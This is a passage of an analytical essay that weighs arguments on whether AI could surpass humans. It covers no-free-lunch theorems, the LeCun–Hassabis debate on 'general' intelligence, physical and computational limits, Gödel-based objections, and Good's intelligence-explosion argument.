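They then examine seven definitions of AGI and related goals, and reject them all. They say a useful definition must describe something feasible, use the word "general" consistently, and give researchers a way to measure progress. They reject the Legg-Hutter score as infeasible because it covers every computable environment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent, because human tasks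 are a narrow selection and "cognitive" leaves out physical skills such as walking. OpenAI's definition refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could finish testing a list of jobs that keeps growing.

These objections are not equally serious. The objection about testing also applies to the Statement on Superintelligence, since "essentially all cognitive tasks" is at least as long a list as OpenAI's. The objection about consistency is mostly about a name. A system that could do every cognitive task that humans can would be just as capable if nobody called it general. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that semantics matter when a word names the goal of a whole field, because the wrong word may lead researchers to aim only at imitating people. That is a good reason to rename the goal, but it doesn't affect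 whether anyone can reach it.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had already made this argument on a podcast in December 2025, where he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said that people think of themselves as general because they can only imagine problems that their minds can handle. He also said that "we suck" at chess because people don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

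Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). The Legg-Hutter score measures universal intelligence, whereas by general intelligence Hassabis meant the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and large AI models have this capacity because they approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. He also found people's imperfect chess less remarkable than the fact that they had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

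Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues answered both men two months later. They denied confusing the two ideas and said that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They think it is far from obvious that brains are roughly Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People don't notice the problems they can't solve because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

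Neither side has a very useful test of generality. An ordinary laptop could run any program with unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. LeCun's test is so strict that nothing can pass it, which puts a person in the same class as a pocket calculator. Fast Company notes that many AI and neuroscience researchers disagree with him on roughly these grounds, because people are plainly generalists compared with calculators.

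Hassabis's point about invention is stronger than his point about Turing machines. Physics and aircraft design did not exist when the human brain evolved, yet people learned to do both, so a brain adapted to one way of life can evidently do much else. LeCun could correctly answer that both are still problems of a kind people can grasp. But a ban on superintelligence is about machines that outperform people at what people do, so those are the problems that matter for it.

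Researchers disagree about what counts as "general". LeCun says that not even humans qualify, while four scholars at the University of California San Diego have concluded that existing language models already constitute AGI "by reasonable standards", as Erika Johnson reported for the university. This disagreement doesn't affect the Statement, which never uses the word.

### Why learning works anyway

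The usual answer to the theorems is that the world has a great deal of structure. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, says that an AGI would have to perform well only in the actual universe. Doing badly in universes where the laws of nature keep changing or where every sequence is random would not matter.

For search, mathematicians have worked out exactly which sets of problems the theorem covers. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the scores among the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. Maps of real mountains fail this condition. Neighbouring points on a mountain usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights at random would produce something like television static. A program that walks uphill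 can therefore do better than chance on real mountains. In an abstract collected on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint report that almost no sets of problems are closed under permutation, and they argue that the sets people meet in practice are unlikely to be.

Wolpert's warning still applies, because a learner's assumptions have to match the world's actual structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for such a match between real data and neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. They measured simplicity as Legg and Hutter did, by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data are almost never simple, since at most about one in a million strings of bits of a given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more. But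 when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in a range of real data sets, most of the labels shrank well below the size that random ones would need.

They then tested whether networks tend toward simple solutions, including on problems the networks were not designed for. In one experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a picture, with one pixel for each entry. They used these pictures to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though the pictures had none of the shapes and edges that such networks rely on. A tendency toward simple solutions accounted for almost all of their success.

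Another experiment used number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions showed this preference especially strongly. The model could have learned the preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of the older model GPT-2 with random settings. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones. At least some of the bias therefore comes from the networks' design.

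Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real AI models. They also note that programmers once designed separate systems by hand for images, language and tables, while one type of network, the transformer, now handles all three. Their experiments are evidence that one kind of learner can be useful across many fields, but they do not show how far above human ability such a learner could rise.

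Ebtekar and colleagues accept the findings but think the explanation is incomplete. Simplicity depends on the programming language one uses, a difficulty that also affects the Legg-Hutter score. And it is circular to justify a bias by its past success. Suppose that simple answers have been right for a thousand problems in a row. If every possible series of problems is equally likely, that record is no evidence that the simple answer to problem 1,001 will be right, just as the first label was no evidence about the other two.

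Evolution doesn't avoid this difficulty either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another, and a world that each day kills every creature whose rule gives the wrong answer. After three days, the survivors have given three right answers. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Natural selection can produce good learners only if some rules were more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of early life, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

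Their own solution is to compare a learner only with rivals that somebody could actually build. A program that contained next year's football results would beat every other forecaster, but nobody can write it today. They consider Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs, as AIXI does. They give it access to q, all the information that its builder has. If M is this predictor, P is any rival program, x is the data, and L is the total penalty for poor predictions, then

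$$L(M,x)-L(P,x)\le I_q(P:x)+c$$

Here I is the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains beyond what is in q, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rival or the data. A rival can do much better than M only if its code already contains some of the answers.

This is a kind of generality that the no-free-lunch theorems allow. The idealised predictor is never far behind a rival that someone could realistically have built, though it isn't the best at every problem. But no computer can run it, and for any predictor that a computer can run, another does better by an unlimited amount on some sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that current AI systems approximate the ideal as preliminary.

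### "Not best at everything" and "not better than people"

Even if LeCun is entirely right about the word "general", that doesn't settle whether a machine can outperform people at human tasks. The example of the three labels shows this. Suppose a person guesses that the second label matches the first but tosses a coin for the third, while a machine guesses that both match the first. The table gives the average number of correct guesses in each case.

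| The two unseen labels | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The totals are equal, as the theorem requires. The machine leads by half a point in the regular case and trails by half a point across the other three combined. If the regular case has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, the machine averages 1.6 and the person 1.3. Anyone living in such a world would want the machine's guesses, and its lower scores in the less likely cases would rarely matter.

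Human cognitive tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. A machine could beat every person at all of them, with the offsetting losses falling on problems that nobody will ever face, such as predicting sequences designed to defeat that particular machine. Chess programs already beat every human at one such task without contradicting any theorem.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the same theorems to argue that learning can be general only relative to a chosen range of tasks, and that choosing a range means giving up the claim to universality. That seems right, but the Statement already specifies a range, the cognitive tasks that humans perform.

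The theorems also apply to people. If they showed that no machine could be better than a human across a wide range of tasks, they would also show that no doctor could diagnose a wide range of diseases better than a coin toss. Wolpert accepts this kind of consequence, pointing out that choosing the theory that best predicts new data does no better, averaged over all possible worlds, than choosing the theory that predicts worst. Almost nobody rejects science because of this. A critic who trusts scientists because some possible worlds deserve more weight than others can't consistently weight them all equally when judging machines.

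The argument from limited energy doesn't depend on equal weights, so it needs a separate answer. It assumes that a system must learn each task from scratch. But a person who learns arithmetic can use it in physics, accounting and cooking, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. They also cite cases where learning one task makes a network worse at another, which is called "negative transfer". How often each happens is an empirical question. People also have limited energy, and the infinite list of tasks, on which each gets almost no energy, is irrelevant to a ban that concerns a finite range of human abilities.

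Goldfeder and colleagues' best evidence is that specialised systems have often performed best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it was designed and trained for that one purpose. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would ever beat a specialist at either. Suppose they are right, and that on some test of protein folding the specialist scores 99, the all-round system 90 and the best human 60. The all-round system still beats the best human by 30 points.

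An all-round system can also contain specialists. Some large models send each query to the part of the network best suited to it, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that such models owe their best performance to this internal specialisation. The difference between one mind and a well-organised collection of experts may matter to an engineer, but the Statement's description depends on what an AI can do, so a developer could hardly escape a ban by explaining that different parts of the system handled different tasks.

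The theorems do rule out any machine that is good at every possible problem. They also give a reason not to generalise from an algorithm's success on a few sample problems, as Wolpert and Macready warned. A machine that beats people on a hundred tested tasks will probably beat them on the next one only if that task resembles the others in ways the machine can use. So anyone who judges from a sample of tasks whether a system is superintelligent is making an assumption about the untested tasks.

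### What LeCun's group expects to build

LeCun does not think human ability is a ceiling. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One reader remarked that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed a talk in Paris in which he said his team at Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

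He disagrees with many supporters of a ban about when such machines will come, how engineers will build them and how dangerous they will be. The Decoder reports that he called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models would not lead to it. He also denied that an intelligent machine would necessarily want to dominate anyone. If he is right, a ban may be premature or unnecessary, but it would still forbid something that could be built.

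Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal in place of AGI. They define it as a system capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of learning useful tasks that humans can't do at all. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Their definition is stricter than the Statement's description because it covers any human task rather than "essentially all" of them. But it is looser in that the system doesn't have to outperform humans by a significant margin or master every task at the same time.

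Suppose such a system took a day to learn each profession and could retain only a few at once. At any time, it would be better than people at a handful of jobs and useless at the rest. But its owner could make a thousand copies and have each learn a different profession, and a day later the copies would outperform people in a thousand professions. The Statement describes AI that "can" significantly outperform all humans. If that includes what a system can learn to do in a day, and the system outperforms people by a large enough margin, LeCun and his colleagues are proposing to build what the Statement would prohibit.

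## The view that computation or physics caps intelligence near the human level

LeCun and his colleagues expect machines to pass human ability even though no machine can be good at everything. Other critics think some law of physics, computation or logic will stop machines before they get that far. Physics, computation and logic do impose limits, but a limit rules out superintelligence only if it is high enough to allow human intelligence and low enough to keep machines from far outperforming people.

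Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind even a superintelligence.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computing takes, how much information fits in a space |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, which run at nature's pace |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are unreachable, and others take time and energy to build |
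| Ignorance | Nobody has complete knowledge or perfectly precise measurements |
| Complexity | Some problems take too long to solve, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Some questions have no method of solution at all |

People are subject to all six limits too. To argue that intelligence is capped near the human level, a critic would have to show that people are already close to one of them. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as simulate a whole human brain.

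### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit of information. It depends on the temperature T, measured from absolute zero, and on Boltzmann's constant k. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is

$$E=kT\ln 2\approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At room temperature, that much power allows

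$$\frac{20}{2.9\times10^{-21}}\approx 7\times10^{21}\ \text{erasures a second}$$

Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the main ways of estimating how much computation the brain does in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He put the most plausible figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) per second, and thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does.

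The ratio of 7 × 10²¹ to 10¹⁵, about seven million, is not a reliable measure of how far below the limit the brain works, because the first figure counts bit erasures and the second counts arithmetic operations. An ordinary chip erases many bits each time it multiplies two numbers, and how many depends on the circuit's design. Carlsmith's figures also describe a computer that could do the brain's tasks, not the physical events inside neurons. And Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept enough information to run each step backwards could in principle avoid much of this energy use.

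If each operation erases a thousand bits, twenty watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure and 70 times his high one. The brain is probably well below the limit, but nobody can say by how much.

How close the brain comes to Landauer's limit matters less than it seems, because the limit sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit but doesn't cap how many bits can be erased. Even if the brain were as efficient as physics allows, a data centre that uses 100 megawatts would have five million times its power.

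Two other limits are so high that they hardly matter here. Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics to argue that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram that comes to about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most this many bits:

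$$I\le\frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln 2}$$

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a sphere about the size and mass of a brain, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between neurons at most, so even at a hundred bits each, they would hold only 10¹⁷ bits.

The speed of light is also a limit far above the speed of signals in the brain. A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 metres a second and takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels three million times faster.

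Physics leaves room for intelligence above the human level, but engineers still have to find out how to turn computation into intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, and that most breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

### Problems that take too long

The argument from complexity is more serious, because on some problems an enormous advantage in computing power makes little difference. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ ways to set n variables, so with 100 variables, a computer that tried a billion billion settings a second could take 40,000 years to try them all.

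3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means in polynomial time, where the work grows with the input size n like n² or n³, for example, rather than like 2ⁿ. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

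Trying every combination of settings takes twice as long with each extra two-valued variable, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. If designing a drug or running a country requires this kind of search, a far more powerful mind might do little better than a person. Pinker raised this difficulty in response to Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein.

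But NP-hardness describes the worst cases. A method can fail on some 3-SAT problems and still quickly solve most of those that come up in practice. Many tasks also don't require the best answer. A delivery company whose route is 1% longer than the shortest one loses very little, and does much better than a rival whose route is 20% longer.

Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, even though they can't compute perfect play. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. Unlike the hardness of 3-SAT, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the ordinary board, because its size is fixed, but that board still has far more positions than any computer could work through.

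They manage this partly by ignoring most of the possibilities. A typical position allows around 35 moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four for each player) means considering more than two trillion sequences. But once a program finds one good reply to a bad move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, this cuts the number of sequences to about three million without changing the result. The program then estimates who is winning at the end of each sequence. Its play is imperfect, but it only has to play better than its human opponent, who can't solve chess either.

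### A proof about learning from human data

The best-known attempt to derive a limit on AI from computational complexity is a theorem about learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues presented it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (circulated in 2023, published in a journal in 2024) and concluded that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

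They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. She wants a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves acceptably in new situations. Let A be the program, s a situation, B the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that would be acceptable in s. The program must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(s)\in B_s]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

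The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour is acceptable. If 5 replies out of 100 would be acceptable, the program has to succeed more than 5% of the time. The margin ε may shrink as the length n of the situations grows, though not too fast. The other conditions are generous too. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Dr. Ingenia has error-free data, can sample it however she likes, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

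The proof connects her task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to decide which of two things is true of a collection of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and one of the two is guaranteed to hold. If Dr. Ingenia had a quick method that always worked, she could run it on these strings and check whether the program it produced beat chance. If it did, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second would be. But under standard assumptions about NP, Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such method can exist.

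Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem using records of human behaviour, but their proof allows the data to follow any pattern a computer can efficiently generate, including codes designed to be unbreakable. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on such codes. The theorem shows only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

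Guerzhoy also showed that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Replacing "human-like cognition" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, leaves every step of the mathematics unchanged, yet neural networks learned that task years ago. The proof would also rule out sorting pictures into dark and bright ones.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers one possible argument, that people can follow algorithms whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know how the algorithms work. But people usually do such work with pen and paper, and the written steps would make the pattern easier to learn. It also isn't clear that people can follow every algorithm in their heads. Any repair would have to allow for a learner's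 built-in assumptions, which are also why the no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent learning in practice. Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails to show that human-like AI is impossible, but doesn't claim to have proved that it is possible.

The theorem's low standard also counts against it. To meet it, a program need only choose acceptable behaviour noticeably more often than chance, which chatbots do in most everyday conversations. Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to imitating people, and chess programs beat people without playing like them.

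*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) goes further and treats replicating human cognition as NP-hard, on the grounds that no algorithm could quickly handle every case. People can't quickly handle every case of an NP-hard problem either, so NP-hardness doesn't distinguish them from machines.

### A hardness assumption that turned out to be false

Many arguments from complexity depend on conjectures, and one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains, it held that, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2ᶜⁿ steps. Even if c were small, doubling n would at least double the exponent.

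Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, now treat the hypothesis as false. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

As n grows, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. It is still about two-thirds with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, ignoring the constant factor and using logarithms to base 2.

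*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that two related conjectures were disproved within a few weeks: a stronger version of the hypothesis, and one about finding three numbers that add up to zero. Researchers had used the hypothesis and both conjectures to argue that the known algorithms for many other problems were close to the best possible. Proving such limits for computers in general, without relying on a conjecture, is still far beyond current techniques.

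Most of the theory still holds in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose relying on an older conjecture, made by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, which allows the exponent to be slightly smaller than n, but not as small as n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, and Brunner and colleagues show that many earlier results remain true with slightly smaller exponents. For some problems, the new methods don't yet provide a faster algorithm even in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the solution must form a connected network.

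Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm has no practical effect. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm beats the best older methods. Even after his improvements, a general 3-SAT problem would need about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. A problem from an easier class would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or roughly 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. He also proved that no algorithm from a broad family that includes Anthropic's could offer a gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

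The new algorithms still take much longer than polynomial time, so they do not refute the conjecture that P does not equal NP. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is therefore as strong as before, and the result about chess does not depend on a conjecture. But experts had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more than 25 years before AI systems refuted it, so anyone who cites a complexity limit as a permanent barrier to AI should say whether the limit has been proved.

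### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms can't prove every true statement about arithmetic if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list it. For any such set, F, he showed how to write a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, F would prove something false. Because F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

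The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. A machine that proves theorems works from some set of axioms, so there is a statement G that it can't prove, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. So for every machine, there is something a person can do that the machine can't. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human understanding involves physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps in the collapse of the quantum wave function.

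The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent. A machine working from F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. This is easy for simple axioms, but nobody could check it for a system as complicated as the one that would describe a human mathematician. Experts also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

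A machine also doesn't have to keep to one set of axioms. A programmer can add G as a new axiom, which produces a stronger system with a new unprovable statement. The programmer can also write a program that repeats this process. Lucas answered that a person can always go one step further. But the systems soon become too complicated for any person to follow, and nobody has shown that people can continue past the point where every machine must stop.

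There are also true statements that a particular person cannot consistently assert. "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true as long as Lucas is consistent. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but it would be odd to infer that they are all more intelligent than Lucas.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would matter little for superintelligence. A machine could be unable to see that certain statements about itself are true and still outperform everyone at medicine, engineering and nearly all of mathematics. The words "essentially all" in the Statement on Superintelligence allow for such exceptions. If the brain does use physics that ordinary computers can't simulate, engineers might one day build devices that use the same physics.

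Some writers draw conclusions that go far beyond Gödel's theorem. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* compares AI systems "trapped by their algorithms" to Gödel's axioms. *The limit of human intelligence* applies the theorem to AI and cites a robot that broke a boy's finger at a Moscow chess event in 2022, when he moved before it had finished its turn. The theorem has nothing to do with that accident, which a better sensor might have prevented.

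### Chaos and missing data

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every T days. If the first measurements are wrong by e, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, it stays useful for

$$t=T\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the measurements a million times more precise extends the forecast by only about 40 days, because a million is about 20 doublings. Another 40 days would require measurements a million times more precise again. Once the forecaster has a good model, more intelligence hardly helps, because the precision of the measurements limits the forecast.

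Missing data sets a similar limit. If two explanations fit all the surviving evidence equally well, no amount of thinking will show which is true. A historian can't recover the contents of a burned letter if nobody copied or described it. Some questions need new experiments, and a study of how a drug affects ageing can't finish until the patients have aged.

These limits are real, and people have already reached them on some tasks. No machine can beat people at predicting fair coin tosses, because the outcomes are random. Narayanan and Kapoor would say almost the same of forecasting geopolitical events. This argument supports a ceiling near human ability, but only for tasks in which chance causes most of the error.

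In many other tasks, people do badly because they miss something in the data or don't have time to read it all. A machine given the same medical records as a doctor could compare them with millions of other cases. People also cope with unpredictable systems by correcting course as they go. A pilot doesn't need to predict every gust of wind, and a machine that reacted a thousand times faster could correct smaller errors sooner.

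### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no machine could have a higher kind of mind than a human's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to universal computers. A simple calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but a machine that can run any program can compute anything another machine can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that a mind, similarly, either can create new explanations or can't. In his view, an artificial mind that could create them would be another person, perhaps with more speed and memory, both of which people can also add to themselves with technology.

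Goldfeder and colleagues would deny that people are universal in this sense. But if Deutsch is right, Albert Einstein and an average physics student were both universal explainers, and Einstein was still far better at physics. If universality allows differences that large between people, it can't rule out an even larger difference between people and a machine.

Speed alone can make a machine outperform people. In principle, a person with pencil, paper and patience can do any calculation that a computer can. At one step a second, though, the person would need more than 30 million years to do what a machine performing 10¹⁵ steps a second does in one second. A machine can therefore meet the Statement's description by having the same kinds of thoughts as people, but much faster.

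Deutsch's point about technology has the same weakness as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no AI is smarter than people using AI. He also believes human-level AI must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject that last step. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that even human-level AI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates their case, arguing that computers can only run mathematical models and that nobody can adequately model a complex system such as a human being in a changing environment.

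Their argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories, so someone who watches long enough learns what to expect. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth. After 100 rounds, the average across all players is more than 130 times the starting sum, while a typical player has about 0.5% of it left.

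Machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life isn't like that, because conversations, markets and societies keep changing in ways that don't repeat, so a system can do very well in training and tests but fail later. They accept the proven result that large neural networks can represent almost any fixed function. But they say the proof doesn't show how to find the right network from limited data, and that human behaviour may not be a fixed function.

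They also answer Deutsch's argument from simulation. The principle that a universal computer can simulate every physical process is a conjecture. Even if it is true, simulating a brain would require the equations for about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, as well as their starting state, which nobody could measure. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's history and would not predict the changing world around it.

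Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will build AI by measuring every particle in a brain, but building AI doesn't require that. Evolution produced brains without equations for them, and engineers train neural networks without knowing in advance how the finished network will work. They would answer that training also produces a model and depends on past data. But the same is true of much human learning, and people face the same changing world.

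Their response is that the brain can deal with new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They also say they are strict materialists. If so, some physical process in the brain produces this ability, and they need to explain why no machine could contain a process that does the same job. Showing that people can't write down the mathematics isn't enough, because the brain evolved without anyone writing it down.

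Calculation can sometimes help even when a process is unpredictable. In the gamble, if a player stakes a quarter of their wealth each time, their wealth rises by 12.5% or falls by 10%. One win and one loss leave them slightly richer, and a short program can find the best stake. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, whose rules may change. That is a fair point about how hard such systems are to handle, but it doesn't show that people already handle them nearly as well as possible.

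Landgrebe and Smith also doubt the evidence that AI systems have general abilities. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems from a popular test. Some models could also reproduce the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith say that such failures weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't prove it impossible, which seems right.

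Their most testable prediction is that machines will not be able to cope with sequences that are absent from their training material. Within three weeks, AI systems cast doubt on it by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis with algorithms that nobody had written before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows explicit rules, unlike a conversation or a war. That would save part of their argument, but they would be conceding that machines can find new things in at least one demanding field.

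### A stall exactly at the human level

Genewein and colleagues think it implausible that AI progress would stop exactly at the human level, because several separate obstacles would have to become impassable at the same point. They think, with low confidence, that progress is more likely either to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence.

Programs have advantages that brains lack. An owner can copy a program along with everything it has learned, run it on faster hardware, and let thousands of copies share their experience. Even if no single system ever became more capable than a person, a large enough group would probably outperform people, at least in the amount of work done. Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much more capable such groups would become as they grew.

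They do mention one obstacle that could stop AI near the human level, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn largely from human-made text and pictures, so they may be confined to concepts that people already have. That would explain why the ceiling is close to human ability, whereas the limits from physics and logic give no reason for it to be there. But this ceiling would come from a particular way of training, and engineers could try to get past it by letting systems learn from experiments, simulations or games, where success doesn't depend on what people already understand.

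## The view that an intelligence explosion cannot happen

Some critics accept that machines may one day outperform people but deny that AI could improve itself fast enough to make years of progress in months. Much of their evidence comes from the history of science and technology, where sustaining the rate of progress has usually taken more and more researchers. Economists have recently modeled the disagreement mathematically, but their results depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

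### Good's argument

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument takes only a few sentences, and it needs an assumption he didn't state, which is step 4 here:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
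3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each new machine improves on the last by enough, and arrives soon enough, for progress to keep speeding up.
5. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once people built an ultraintelligent machine. If people can build such a machine, it can presumably design a better one, since it is a better designer than they are, unless it is already near some limit. One weakness of this argument is that Good compared the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people with very expensive computers build today's AI models. A machine could outdo each of them and still achieve less than all of them together, though its owner could make up the difference by running many copies.

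The unstated assumption is much more doubtful. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 22%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

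### Chollet on brains and civilisations

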